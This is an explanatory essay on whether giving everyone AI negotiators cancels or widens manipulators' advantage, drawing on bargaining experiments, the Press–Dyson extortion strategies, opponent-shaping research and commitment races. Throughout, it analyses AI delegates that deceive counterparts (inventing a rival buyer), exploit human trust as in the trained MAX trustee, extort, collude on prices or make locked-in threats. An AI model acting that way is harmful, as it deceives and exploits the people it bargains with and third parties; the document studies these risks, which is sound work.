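# Does giving everyone AI negotiators cancel or increase the advantage of manipulators?

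## What a retargetable AI negotiator is and what an even match would mean

An AI negotiator is an AI system that bargains for a user, advises a user who is bargaining, or mediates between parties. Most current ones use large language models, so they can haggle by email, customer-service chat or phone. A negotiator that acts for only one party is a delegate, and the person or organisation it acts for is its principal. A mediator serves all the parties and looks for terms they can all accept.

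Mediators and delegates both need to understand, to some degree, what the people involved want, what they would settle for, and how they will respond to an offer or a remark. A negotiator's counterpart model is what it has learned about these things. A mediator can use the model to find a deal that both sides like, and a delegate can use it to find out how much the other side will concede. Either can also use it for manipulation, which means influencing a party by deceiving it or exploiting its weaknesses rather than by giving it good reasons or better terms. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of an online course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats nearly every capability for influencing others as dual-use in this way, including opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its moves for their effect on what another agent learns.

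### From reading the other party to sending an offer

Designs differ, but the work mostly consists of four steps. The negotiator infers the other party's wants and limits, predicts how that party would respond to various offers, searches for the offer and wording with the best predicted result, and sends it.

*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) sets out one method for the inference step. A language model reads each remark and records what it is about and the speaker's attitude to it. For example, it records "Delivery matters more to us than price" as a preference for delivery over price. The method combines these records with evidence from the speaker's offers to estimate the probability of each set of preferences the speaker might have. It assumes that people are broadly truthful about what they want, which is a strong assumption in bargaining.

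Prediction and search are easiest to see in the system described in *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025), which negotiates over how to divide campsite supplies. An optimisation program generates candidate offers. A language model then plays the partner and rates each offer five times, which gives an estimate of how likely the partner is to accept it. The system combines that estimate with a judgement of how well each offer fits a bargaining tactic, and puts the offer with the highest total in its message.

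### One sale, scored two ways

Suppose a seller will accept no less than 40 and a buyer will pay no more than 80. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept before walking away. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI negotiators, uses the standard definitions of gain, in which a price *p* gives the seller *p* − 40 and the buyer 80 − *p*. At any price between 40 and 80, the two gains add up to 40. This total is the surplus, which the deal creates and the parties divide.

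Suppose a negotiator has worked out both limits and predicts how likely the buyer is to accept each price. The chances below are invented, and the seller would take any of these prices.

| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Chance that the buyer accepts | Chance × product of both gains | Chance × seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 30 | 100% | 300 | 10 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 95% | **380** | 19 |
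| 70 | 30 | 10 | 80% | 240 | **24** |
| 75 | 35 | 5 | 60% | 105 | 21 |
| 80 | 40 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 4 |

Multiplying the two gains is a classic way to score a bargain fairly, because the product is zero if either side gains nothing. The product is highest where the gains are equal, so a mediator that uses this score proposes 60. A delegate that counts only the seller's gain proposes 70. Both use the same inference, predictions and list of offers, which make up everything before the last two columns, and they differ only in how they score outcomes.

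Better predictions also help the delegate more than the mediator. If the negotiator knew for certain that the buyer would accept anything up to 80, the mediator would still propose 60, but the delegate would propose 80 and take the whole surplus.

Asking for 70 is hard bargaining but not yet manipulation, which depends on what the delegate says to win acceptance. Suppose a false claim about another interested buyer would raise the chance of acceptance at 75 from 60% to 80%. The delegate's expected gain at that price would then be 28, compared with 24 from an honest offer of 70, so a search over messages will choose the lie unless a rule excludes it. The mediator's score has a milder version of the same flaw. If a lie raised the chance of acceptance at 60 from 95% to 100%, the score would rise from 380 to 400. A mediator that scores prices fairly can therefore still be dishonest, so a trustworthy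 one also needs limits on how it gets people to agree.

Unlike a sale where only the price is negotiated, most real disputes involve several issues that the parties care about to different degrees. Trading a concession on one issue for a concession on another can then increase the total surplus. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) found that an AI mediator suggested such trade-offs significantly more often than human mediators did. In disputes with a lot of room for joint gain, sellers also earned more points with the AI mediator.

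Real AI negotiators fall well short of the all-knowing delegate. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language models against simulated buyers and sellers with hidden limits. In episodes where a deal was possible, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, took 69% of the surplus on average. The weakest, GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model included as a lower reference point, took 19%. None of the frontier models' estimates of the other side became more accurate over ten rounds of talks. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities about its counterpart closed only 1% of the gap between its play and the best possible play. Stronger models have come out since the paper appeared in May 2026, and the counterparts were programs, but the result suggests that a negotiator can have an accurate model of its counterpart and still lack the skill to use it.

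### Retargeting

Retargeting a negotiator means changing the goal it serves, for example from joint benefit to one side's gain, while keeping its skills and its model of the counterpart. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) formally defines a related concept. In that paper, a decision procedure is retargetable from outcome A to outcome B if changing a parameter it takes as input can switch its choice from A to B. In the sale above, the parameter is the scoring rule, and changing it moves the offer from 60 to 70.

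In *ASTRA* the parameter is a single number, λ. The optimisation program looks for the offer that maximises

own points + (1 − λ) × partner's points,

subject to a cap on its own points. With λ at 0 the partner's points count as much as the agent's own, and with λ at 1 they do not count at all. The agent adjusts λ during the talks, to around 0.9 against a partner who is getting greedier and around 0.3 against one who is getting more generous. So the same machinery slides between cooperation and self-interest within one conversation.

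The clearest demonstration on people predates today's language models. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) used a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and chooses how many to hand over. The experimenters triple that amount and pass it to a trustee, who decides how much to send back. If the trustee keeps everything, the investor soon hands over little.

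The researchers first collected games from 232 people in the investor's role and fitted a small neural network to them, which predicted how much a person would invest next given the game so far. (The paper's text says that the investor played at random at this stage, but Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* links to a version of the game with random repayments. That makes more sense, since the network had to learn from human investments.)

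They then froze this network and trained two AI trustees against it. Both received the same inputs, learned by the same method and chose from the same five repayments, from 0% to 100%. Only their rewards differed. The reward for one, called MAX, was the amount it kept in each round, which was three times the investment minus the repayment. The other, called FAIR, got no reward until the last round, when it received a penalty equal to the difference between the two players' total earnings.

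New people then played against the trained agents, 209 against MAX and 155 against FAIR. MAX earned significantly more than FAIR, and FAIR left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings (p < 0.001 for both). When people invested very little at the start, both agents made large repayments to build trust, so an investor who saw only the first few rounds could easily have mistaken one agent for the other. MAX later cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. FAIR settled into repaying in proportion to the investment. When a person invested about 10 units, it returned roughly 30% of the tripled sum, which left each player with about 20.

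Results from another game in the same paper suggest how much of this power came from the model of people. An agent tried to steer players towards one of two buttons while assigning both the same number of rewards. Human players chose the target button 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards. In simulation, an agent trained on human data got a model of human players to choose the target 76% of the time, while an agent trained on a standard learning algorithm got the same model to choose it 58% of the time.

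The trust game is very different from a real negotiation. The players earned a cent per unit, and the agents could influence them only through repayments, not words. Both agents did slightly worse against people than in simulation. Only the counterpart model carried over from one goal to the other, and the researchers trained a new agent for each. Retargeting a language model can be much easier, because a new instruction may be enough. Vertice (2026), a company that sells a negotiation agent for software purchases, already lets customers choose which outcomes to prioritise and set the tone of the talks.

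### Two kinds of equal access

Universal access means everyone can obtain a negotiator, though not necessarily an equally good one. Symmetric access means the parties to a negotiation have equally capable negotiators. The capability gap is the difference in bargaining skill between the two sides' models, and it can be very large even with universal access.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) splits the question into availability (whether someone can use an agent at all), quality (how good it is) and quantity (how many they can run). Giving everyone an agent equalizes only availability. Consumer agents already come in tiers. Meta's agent Muse has a free version, while OpenAI's Dots comes with a $100 subscription, according to NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026). A company can also run many agents in parallel where a household runs one.

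Even the ability to use an AI negotiator depends partly on the other side. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* reported that Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase have banned agents from carrying out transactions for consumers. A customer can therefore have a good agent and be unable to use it for transactions with these companies.

The distinction between universal and symmetric access also matters for remedies. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses baseline services, which are meant to make access universal by giving everyone some agent, and credentials, which are meant to make access symmetric by letting an agent deal only with others of similar capability.

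Symmetric access would not guarantee a price of 60, either, because a party with better alternatives would still have an advantage. If the seller in the example had a firm offer of 70 from someone else, the seller's reservation price would be 70, and two equally skilled negotiators would bargain over the range from 70 to 80.

### What could cancel out

People arguing about whether AI negotiators "cancel out" often conflate three outcomes: the gap between the parties, the total they spend on bargaining, and the harm to people outside the deal. One of these can fall while another rises.

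Suppose a skilled seller used to get 70 from an unskilled buyer, so the seller gained 30 and the buyer 10. Now both have equally good negotiators and the price falls to 60, so each gains 20. But if each has to spend 8 on tools, data and time to keep up with the other, each is left with 12. The buyer is slightly better off than before, but the two have spent 16 of the original 40 on competing with each other. The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* raises this worry about a costly arms race between shoppers and businesses.

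Bargaining can also waste surplus when talks end without a deal. When Kwon and colleagues tested their agent against an ordinary AI partner, it walked away from 16% of the talks, compared with 4% when they switched off the part that optimises offers. Counting failed talks, optimisation raised the agent's average score from 20.1 to 21.2 points and lowered its partner's from 16.4 to 13.0.

A negotiation can harm outsiders even when there is no gap between the parties and they waste nothing. Two competing suppliers, for example, might use evenly matched agents to agree quickly and cheaply to keep their prices high, at their customers' expense. The Cooperative AI Foundation course points out that no clear technical line separates cooperation from collusion, so making agents better at cooperating doesn't necessarily reduce this harm. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms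 learned to hold prices above the competitive level.

### Who uses them now

Large companies were the first to use AI negotiators. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them at scale to negotiate binding terms with suppliers. Walmart's come from Pactum, whose bots have extended the retailer's payment terms across thousands of suppliers, according to Pactum's website as cited in Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026). Pactum (2026) says its users include over 50 of the world's largest enterprises. Vertice reports average savings of 18% over more than 4,000 live negotiations, and says its agent draws on a private dataset of more than 250,000 contracts. The savings figure comes from Vertice, which sells the agent, and isn't compared with what human buyers would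 have achieved.

Consumers began to catch up in autumn 2026. Meta says more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up a Muse agent within six weeks of its September launch. One of them, a retired technology worker in Houston, told NEPM that his agent had phoned to cancel one subscription and negotiate a lower price on another, saving him about $500 a year. Clubic's *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards* describes an engineer who had ChatGPT negotiate his Verizon internet bill after a rival offered him a faster line for $50 a month. After just over an hour of chat with customer service, the price fell from $94.99 to $69.99 a month.

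Anthropic has let its models trade employees' belongings in an experiment called Project Deal and is now consulting law firms about how agents should bargain for users, according to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, which summarises a Financial Times story. In the same article, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who studies negotiation between AI agents, describes two possible outcomes that correspond to the two sides of the debate. The levelling position holds that wide access gives ordinary people the bargaining skill once limited to those who could afford a professional, which leaves the parties evenly matched and removes the manipulator's advantage. The widening position holds that unscrupulous users, first movers and those with better models, computing power and data will get more out of the same tools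 than everyone else and pull further ahead.

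## The case that equal access cancels manipulation advantages

Supporters of the levelling position have different aims. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes giving every person an AI delegate to bargain over everything from street noise to factory emissions. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) want negotiation tools mainly to help rival AI labs and countries find alternatives to racing each other. Scholars of negotiation and civil justice tend to hope, more modestly, that people who can't afford a lawyer or a negotiation course will get some of the same help.

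80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, makes the claim about power most directly in its guide *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*. It accepts that the most powerful actors will get better technology by default, and that groups with negotiation tools could use them to gain illegitimate advantages over groups without. But it argues that wide access could stop any one group from getting dangerously far ahead. It also guesses that few people are truly malicious. That is less reassuring in bargaining than elsewhere, because a seller who isn't malicious may still exaggerate to get a higher price.

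None of these writers fully explains why equal tools would cancel each other out. Most of the explanation has to come from work in economics and game theory that predates today's AI negotiators.

### An advocate for everyone

Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, starts from an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. If bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal that left both better off, without regulation. In practice they have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them, and these transaction costs often exceed what the deal is worth. Krier expects AI agents to cut these costs enough to make such deals routine. A delivery truck's agent could detect that a family with an asthmatic child charges a high price for diesel fumes on its street, and then pay or take another route.

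Coalitions are the part of the proposal most relevant to manipulation. One resident of a poor neighbourhood has little power against a factory that wants to increase its emissions, and organising 10,000 residents has always cost too much. If their delegates can organise instantly, the factory faces a single counterpart with a single price. It can no longer negotiate with each household separately and, for example, tell each that the others have already signed.

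Krier also looks for rules that give people no reason to lie. Homeowners facing a developer would each privately enter the lowest sum they would accept, and software would combine the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same payout for everyone. Krier argues that a homeowner who overstates their minimum gains nothing and risks losing the deal. This is right for most of the group, but if everyone has to agree, the payout must be at least as high as the highest figure entered, so the person who enters that figure can raise the payout by exaggerating. For people who keep naming absurd prices, Krier suggests a fee that rises with the price they claim.

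Krier concedes that poorer people may have worse agents in the short run, but expects the cost of a good agent to fall towards zero and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Until the cost falls, governments or charities could fund basic agents, much as they fund public defenders, or hand out vouchers modelled on Sweden's school vouchers. Competition would keep agents loyal, since users could easily drop a bad one.

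The phone comparison is the weakest step. Paying for more computing power may well make a negotiator better, whereas a more expensive handset doesn't make a phone call go better. A commenter on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, objected that abilities might vary much more among AI agents than among people, which would favour the rich. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, shares Krier's expectation that agents will cut transaction costs dramatically, but also treats a user's results as depending on the agent's capability. Competition keeps an agent loyal to its user only if the user chose it. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Power of AI to Shape Negotiations* warns that powerful clients may impose their choice of agent on smaller counterparts.

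Krier also accepts that a good delegate can't make up for a weak starting position. Even without manipulation, a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash now.

### From no help to some help

The simplest argument that equal access would level negotiations is that the largest gap today is between people with expert help and people with none. According to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025), Americans file 20 million civil cases a year, and in 75% of them at least one party has no lawyer. Many of these cases concern evictions, debts or foreclosures, and many defendants lose by default because they never turn up. Wang's *New Toolkit Helps Mediators Manage Power Imbalances Within Eviction Cases* (2026) describes a common scene in eviction mediation, in which an experienced attorney faces a tenant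 who is unsure what to say or what the terms of the agreement mean.

That tenant is easy to mislead because they have nobody to ask if the attorney implies that moving out by Friday is the only option. Even a mediocre AI adviser could tell the tenant that other options exist, but it would tell the attorney nothing new.

Whether the gap narrows in general depends on whether the tool replaces skill or adds to it. Suppose the tenant's bargaining skill is 2 out of 10 and the attorney's is 8. If the tool raises everyone below 6 to 6 and does nothing for the rest, the gap falls from 6 points to 2. If it adds two points to everybody, the gap stays at 6. If the attorney is also better at using the tool, the gap grows. The levelling position holds only if the tool's effect is close to the first case.

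*When AI Joins the Table* gives this argument some support. In its experiment, 120 senior executives negotiated the sale of a law library, with language models available to one side, both sides or neither. When only the buyers had them, the buyers did 48.2% better than their counterparts, and when only the sellers had them, the sellers did 40.6% better. When both had them, the two sides' gains differed by 2.2%, which the study calls a "technological equilibrium", and joint gains were 84.4% higher than in talks without AI. This is good evidence that the advantage of being the only side with the tool can disappear once the other side gets it too. However, all the participants were experienced negotiators who had attended a 2.5-hour training session, so the two sides were probably well matched to begin with. The experiment didn't pair novices with experts, which is the difference in skill that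 matters to the tenant.

Evidence that AI coaching helps less experienced negotiators is mixed. At a 2025 summit organised by the Program on Negotiation (2025), Michael Morris of Columbia University presented ACE, an AI coach that gives users feedback on their mistakes and is meant partly for people without access to negotiation teaching. When people negotiated twice in a row, ACE's feedback improved their performance significantly more than no feedback or another kind of feedback. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) compared a purpose-built AI coach, ChatGPT and a traditional handbook among 267 people. Participants liked rehearsing with the AI, but its advice often came in wordy fragments that left them uncertain or overwhelmed, and the researchers concluded that their findings challenge the assumption that AI is superior. Cheap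 handbooks have been around for decades, so a coach that is no better than a handbook won't do much to close the gap between less and more experienced negotiators.

A delegate that does the bargaining itself would avoid this problem, because its principal wouldn't have to absorb advice and act on it under pressure. But the delegate could make serious errors of its own. According to a session description from the A2J Network Conference (2026), a meeting on access to justice, 70–80% of people without lawyers in some settings already use ChatGPT or similar tools for their cases. Some win appeals they would never have filed without AI, and some submit documents full of invented case citations. A tenant acting alone usually can't catch an invented citation before filing, as a law firm can.

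Supporters of wide access think AI help should be compared with no help at all. In Thomson Reuters Institute's *Scaling justice* (2026), Demetrios Karis of Bentley University likens withholding these tools to withholding life-saving medicine because of possible side effects. This is a strong argument for letting people have the tools, but a weaker argument that the people with least will gain most. The scholars at the summit expected AI to reach people who now go without help, but people who already have help could still gain more.

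### When both sides can check the facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when giving each side a better advocate would reduce spin rather than double it. They considered a decision-maker who must rely on biased parties for information. The information is verifiable, so a party can leave things out but can't make them up.

A sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need to hear from two parties. A judge who knows that landlords keep move-in inspection reports, and notices that this landlord hasn't produced one, will suspect that the report helps the tenant. An unsophisticated judge doesn't make that inference and considers only the documents presented. A second party isn't generally enough to protect such a judge, but even this judge can reach the right decision if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

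Suppose a landlord claims 500 from a tenant's deposit and has photographs of 500 worth of damage. A move-in report shows that 200 worth of it was there before the tenant arrived, so the right award is 300. The judge would award 500 based on the photographs alone, so the tenant produces the report, which brings the award down to 300. If the judge had instead been about to award nothing, the landlord would have produced the photographs. The tenant has a reason to produce another document if the award is above 300, and the landlord has one if it is below 300, but at 300 neither has anything useful left to add.

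This result supports the levelling position, because many tenants already have the report but don't know that it matters, and an AI negotiator could tell them to bring it. Much manipulation relies on mentioning only the facts that favor the manipulator, and good advice helps the other party counter this.

The result depends on several conditions, though:

- Each side must have the evidence that helps it, or be able to get it. If only the landlord has the report, the best that the tenant's delegate can do is tell the judge to ask for it.
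- The parties must actually be opposed on the point at issue. Two suppliers who agree to keep prices high both want to hide that agreement, so neither will expose it.
- Someone has to decide on the evidence. A court or an arbitrator does this, but in an ordinary sale the buyer and seller have only each other and their advisers.
- The important claims must be verifiable, and in bargaining they often aren't.

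The last condition is the hardest to meet. Eidenmüller (2024), in *Game Over*, gives the example of a negotiator who falsely claims to have a good alternative to the deal. A buyer's delegate can guard against this lie by ignoring any rival offer it hasn't seen in writing. But no document proves the lowest price a seller would accept, or how badly a tenant needs to stay. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that AI tools could process private information in perfect confidence. Parties could then tell a machine things they would hide from each other, though they could still lie to it.

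### Exploitation that the victim can't see

One party can exploit another without making false claims if the victim doesn't understand what the other party is doing. A clear example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

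Theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair split in this game. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a whole family of them. A player X who uses one can guarantee that, over many rounds,

X's score − 1 = 3 × (Y's score − 1),

whatever Y does. The 1 is what each gets if both always defect, so for every unit that Y gains above this floor, X gains three. X can pick another factor than 3. For this one, X only has to remember the previous round and cooperate with these probabilities:

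- 11/13 if both cooperated
- 1/2 if X cooperated and Y defected
- 7/26 if X defected and Y cooperated
- 0 if both defected

Suppose Y always cooperates. X then eventually cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and defects in the other 4. X averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, and Y averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11, or about 1.91. Mutual cooperation would have given each of them 3.

Y has no better reply if X never changes strategy. Always defecting would leave Y with a score of 1. Press and Dyson simulated players who improved their own scores in small steps without considering what X was trying to do. Every one ended up cooperating fully, which is where X earns most, so even a player that is very good at learning can end up exploited.

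If everyone has the scheme, two extortioners can face each other. Each enforces its own version of the equation, so X's gain above 1 must be three times Y's, and Y's must be three times X's. Both can be true only if both gains are zero. Neither extortioner ever cooperates after a round in which both defected, so after the first such round they both defect in every later one. The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, describes the same outcome. A player who uses tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, also ends up in permanent mutual defection against an extortioner.

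| What Y does against a factor-3 extortioner | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the same extortion strategy | 1 | 1 |

An extortioner earns 3.73 points a round from a cooperative victim but only 1 from another extortioner, so extortion loses its value as it spreads. Two extortioners earn the same amount, but each gets 2 points a round less than if both had cooperated, so most of the surplus is lost. If equal access cancels the advantage of manipulation in this way, that is a weak argument for equal access.

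A player who understands the scheme can do better, because the game then becomes an ultimatum. X in effect proposes an unfair division, and Y can accept it or refuse by defecting. If Y refuses instead of giving in, Y loses 0.91 a round and X loses 2.73. The factor that made the deal so good for X also makes X's loss three times as large as Y's. If X notices this, X has a reason to lower the factor, perhaps all the way to 1, at which the two scores are equal.

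Two players who both know the mathematics can do even better, because another strategy in the family lets each player fix the other's score anywhere from 1 to 3. They can agree to give each other 3, and neither can gain by defecting, because neither controls their own score. This is the most attractive version of the levelling argument, in which the AI negotiator gives the victim the understanding they lacked and the parties move from exploitation to an even bargain.

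But understanding extortion helps only if resistance can still change the extortioner's strategy. Press and Dyson imagine a player who sets the strategy and goes to lunch, which makes the opponent's resistance pointless. Delegates make this easy, since a principal can give a delegate fixed instructions and stop listening. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt worry that such tools could lead to a race to extort others with credible threats. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. When the games were long and people knew they faced a computer, the extortionate program earned more than a generous one. More than half of the extortionate programs ended with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. Knowing that the opponent was a machine didn't protect people, and may even have encouraged them to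 give in, since they had no reason to expect a program to relent.

The victim also needs alternatives good enough to make refusal a realistic option. Jared Curhan, a negotiation professor quoted by MIT Sloan, notes that a side with very poor alternatives may stay at the table even when the other side treats it coldly. Equal understanding doesn't guarantee an equal split either. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* cites the folk theorem, a standard result in game theory. Under this theorem, a game like this one has many stable outcomes if it is repeated for long enough, and in most of them one player gets more than the other.

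Finally, refusing an offer now to get better terms later makes sense only if the parties will deal with each other again. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that if the players meet only once, or for a known number of rounds, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Someone buying a used car from a stranger is in this position. The seller can't run a long extortion scheme either, but can still cheat the buyer with one convincing lie.

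### Agents that anticipate each other's learning

In Press and Dyson's analysis, the victim adapts while the extortioner's strategy stays fixed. Researchers on opponent shaping study what happens when both sides learn and account for each other's learning.

An ordinary learning agent adjusts its strategy to raise its own score and treats the other player as a fixed part of the world. Two such agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually learn to defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, changed one thing. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' strategies and V₁ for the first agent's expected score. Instead of maximising V₁(θ₁, θ₂), their agent, called LOLA, maximises

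V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the adjustment that the second agent is about to make to improve its own score. The first agent's behaviour affects that adjustment. If exploiting the second agent would teach it to defect, the loss now shows up in the first agent's calculation.

When two LOLA agents played each other, they learned tit-for-tat and so cooperated, even though each was maximising only its own score.

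LOLA earned more than an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, so each player had a reason to switch to it. But once both used LOLA, an agent that tried to outsmart it by anticipating one level further gained nothing extra. Foerster and colleagues suggest that, among learning methods of this type, both players using LOLA is a stable outcome. If real negotiators behaved like this, the first adopters would have an advantage until everyone else followed, and the arms race would end in cooperation.

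These results may not carry over to real negotiations. The games were small, and LOLA's basic method reads the other agent's internal settings directly, although the researchers also tested a version that infers them from behaviour. LOLA also models other LOLA agents incorrectly. *COLA* (2022) calls it "arrogant" because each agent assumes that it is shaping a naive learner and doesn't account for being shaped in return.

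Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to a simpler rule. A move's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's average result in the same situation. An ordinary learner makes a move more likely if its own advantage, A₁, is positive. Their agent uses

A₁ + c × H × A₂,

where A₂ is the other agent's advantage, H is the running total of the first agent's own past advantages, with recent ones counting for more, and c is a positive constant.

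Suppose c is 1, and a concession would lower the agent's payoff by 1 and raise the other side's by 1. If past dealings have gone well and H is 2, the total is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, so the agent learns to concede more often. If they have gone badly and H is −2, the total is −3, and it learns to concede less. The agent therefore rewards a partner who has treated it well and punishes one who hasn't. In the prisoner's dilemma, this again produced something close to tit-for-tat. In a coin-collecting game, the trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with a partner that always cooperated, and didn't let one that always defected exploit them. That is roughly how one would want a widely available negotiator to behave, and quite unlike Press and Dyson's extortioner, which does best against the most cooperative partner.

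Giving everyone a negotiator won't by itself produce this behaviour. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that when language models learned together by standard methods, they drifted towards greedy play in every social dilemma tested, which is why the researchers turned to Advantage Alignment. With ordinary training, equal access could therefore leave everyone with equally greedy negotiators. In a parallel from hiring, a reader commenting on Krier's essay says that AI makes it trivial for every applicant to send out customised CVs, which makes it harder to match people with jobs.

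Cooperation between equals may also depend on how much information they have about each other. Duque and colleagues tested their method in a negotiation game in which two agents divide a set of items. In the original game, each agent sees only its own values for the items. The researchers made both sides' values public because their agent learns from an estimate of how well the other side is doing, which would have given it an unfair edge over ordinary learners if the values were private.

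## The case that wide access favours manipulators

People who expect manipulators to pull ahead argue that the skills supporters of levelling count on are also useful for manipulation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020), a research agenda for AI that cooperates well, explains how these skills can serve coercion. An agent that has learned to make others believe its honest messages knows much of what it needs to make them believe a lie. An agent that can commit itself to an action can make credible threats as well as credible promises. Training may not separate the good uses from the bad ones, because competition between groups is a powerful way to teach cooperation but also teaches coercion.

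The same agenda contains one of the clearest statements of the levelling position. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that if everyone gets better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, just as two chess players who both train hard stay about evenly matched relative to before. They think this is most true of coercion that moves wealth between parties without destroying any, as most hard bargaining does.

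The chess comparison assumes that both players benefit equally from training. There are four reasons, from different writers, to doubt that AI negotiators benefit both sides equally.

### Equal access is not equal use

In the earlier sale, where the seller would take 40 and the buyer would pay 80, the seller's expected gain was 24 with an honest delegate and 28 with a delegate free to invent a rival buyer. A seller who won't lie gives up an expected 4 on every such sale, however widely available the tool is.

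Sharp and colleagues note that some people and organisations decline to use agents for ethical or practical reasons. Sharp and colleagues also count an agent's disposition as part of its quality, since aggression can help in a negotiation but hurt in customer service. Two people with the same model can therefore end up with unequal negotiators because one of them asked for a polite agent.

Some unscrupulous uses of AI involve no lying. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Anyone could have done this by phone, but hardly anyone would have spent an evening on it. Once an assistant removes the tedium, only scruples stop people from doing this, and diners who have scruples may find every restaurant full. Similarly, a buyer's AI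 delegate could open talks with fifty suppliers just to collect their lowest prices.

The argument holds only if manipulators gain more from manipulation than they lose by it. The seller's extra 4 doesn't include losses from a buyer who discovers the lie and backs out, leaves a bad review or sues. An honest user can also use the tool's manipulative skills defensively, for example by asking it whether the rival buyer sounds invented. So the argument applies best to one-off deals between strangers that involve claims nobody can check.

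### Early users set terms that last

A temporary lead can bring benefits for years if the leader uses it to lock in the terms. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns of commitment races, in which each party hurries to bind itself to a demand before the other does. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to visibly throw out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve.

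Clifton uses these payoffs for a threat, with the target's payoff first:

| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the threatener commits first, for example by giving a delegate instructions that nobody can change, the target loses 5 by giving in and 10 by refusing, so it gives in. But if the target has already committed to refusing all threats, the threatener would lose 2 by making a threat and gain nothing, so it doesn't make one. The two sides could have equally good delegates in both cases, and the order of commitment would still change each side's payoff by 5. If both commit without seeing what the other has done, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2, so racing to commit first can leave both worse off than if neither had tried.

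Early users of AI negotiators can keep their advantage without making threats, because the terms they win become the starting point for later negotiations. A retailer whose AI negotiator has won 90 days to pay its suppliers will treat 90 days as normal at the next renewal, even if the suppliers have AI negotiators of their own by then.

Early wins can also weaken the loser's reason to compete. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) models a contest as a series of battles. The fraction of a win's value that a player can expect to gain from a battle depends on how much each side values winning relative to the other. In the simplest case, where each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, two sides that value the win equally can each expect to gain a quarter of that value.

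Suppose two suppliers compete for a second contract. The supplier that won the first already has its machines on site, so the second contract is worth three times as much to it as to its rival. The rival can expect to gain only a sixteenth of what the contract would be worth to it, and may not compete if preparing a bid costs anything.

Some early terms will last much longer than others. A broadband contract may run for one year and a mortgage for 25. Sharp and colleagues warn that patterns in the use of agents become far harder to change once entrenched. Their warning is a reason to worry about the order in which people get these tools, but it doesn't show that most early terms will survive the next renewal.

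### Better versions for those who can pay

Hammond and colleagues worry about a world in which "might makes right" and stronger or more numerous agents persuade, out-negotiate or exploit weaker ones. In early 2025 they thought that AI capabilities were not much more unequally distributed than other internet services and subscriptions. They expected the inequality to grow as models came to rely more on computing done while they work on a task. If more computing during a negotiation makes an agent bargain better, people who can spend more on it will have an advantage.

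The two sides of a small dispute also have very different incentives to pay for computing. A phone company that works out how to defend a $20 fee can spread the cost over a million customers, while each customer has only $20 at stake. Even a rich customer wouldn't spend $100 on computing to avoid the fee.

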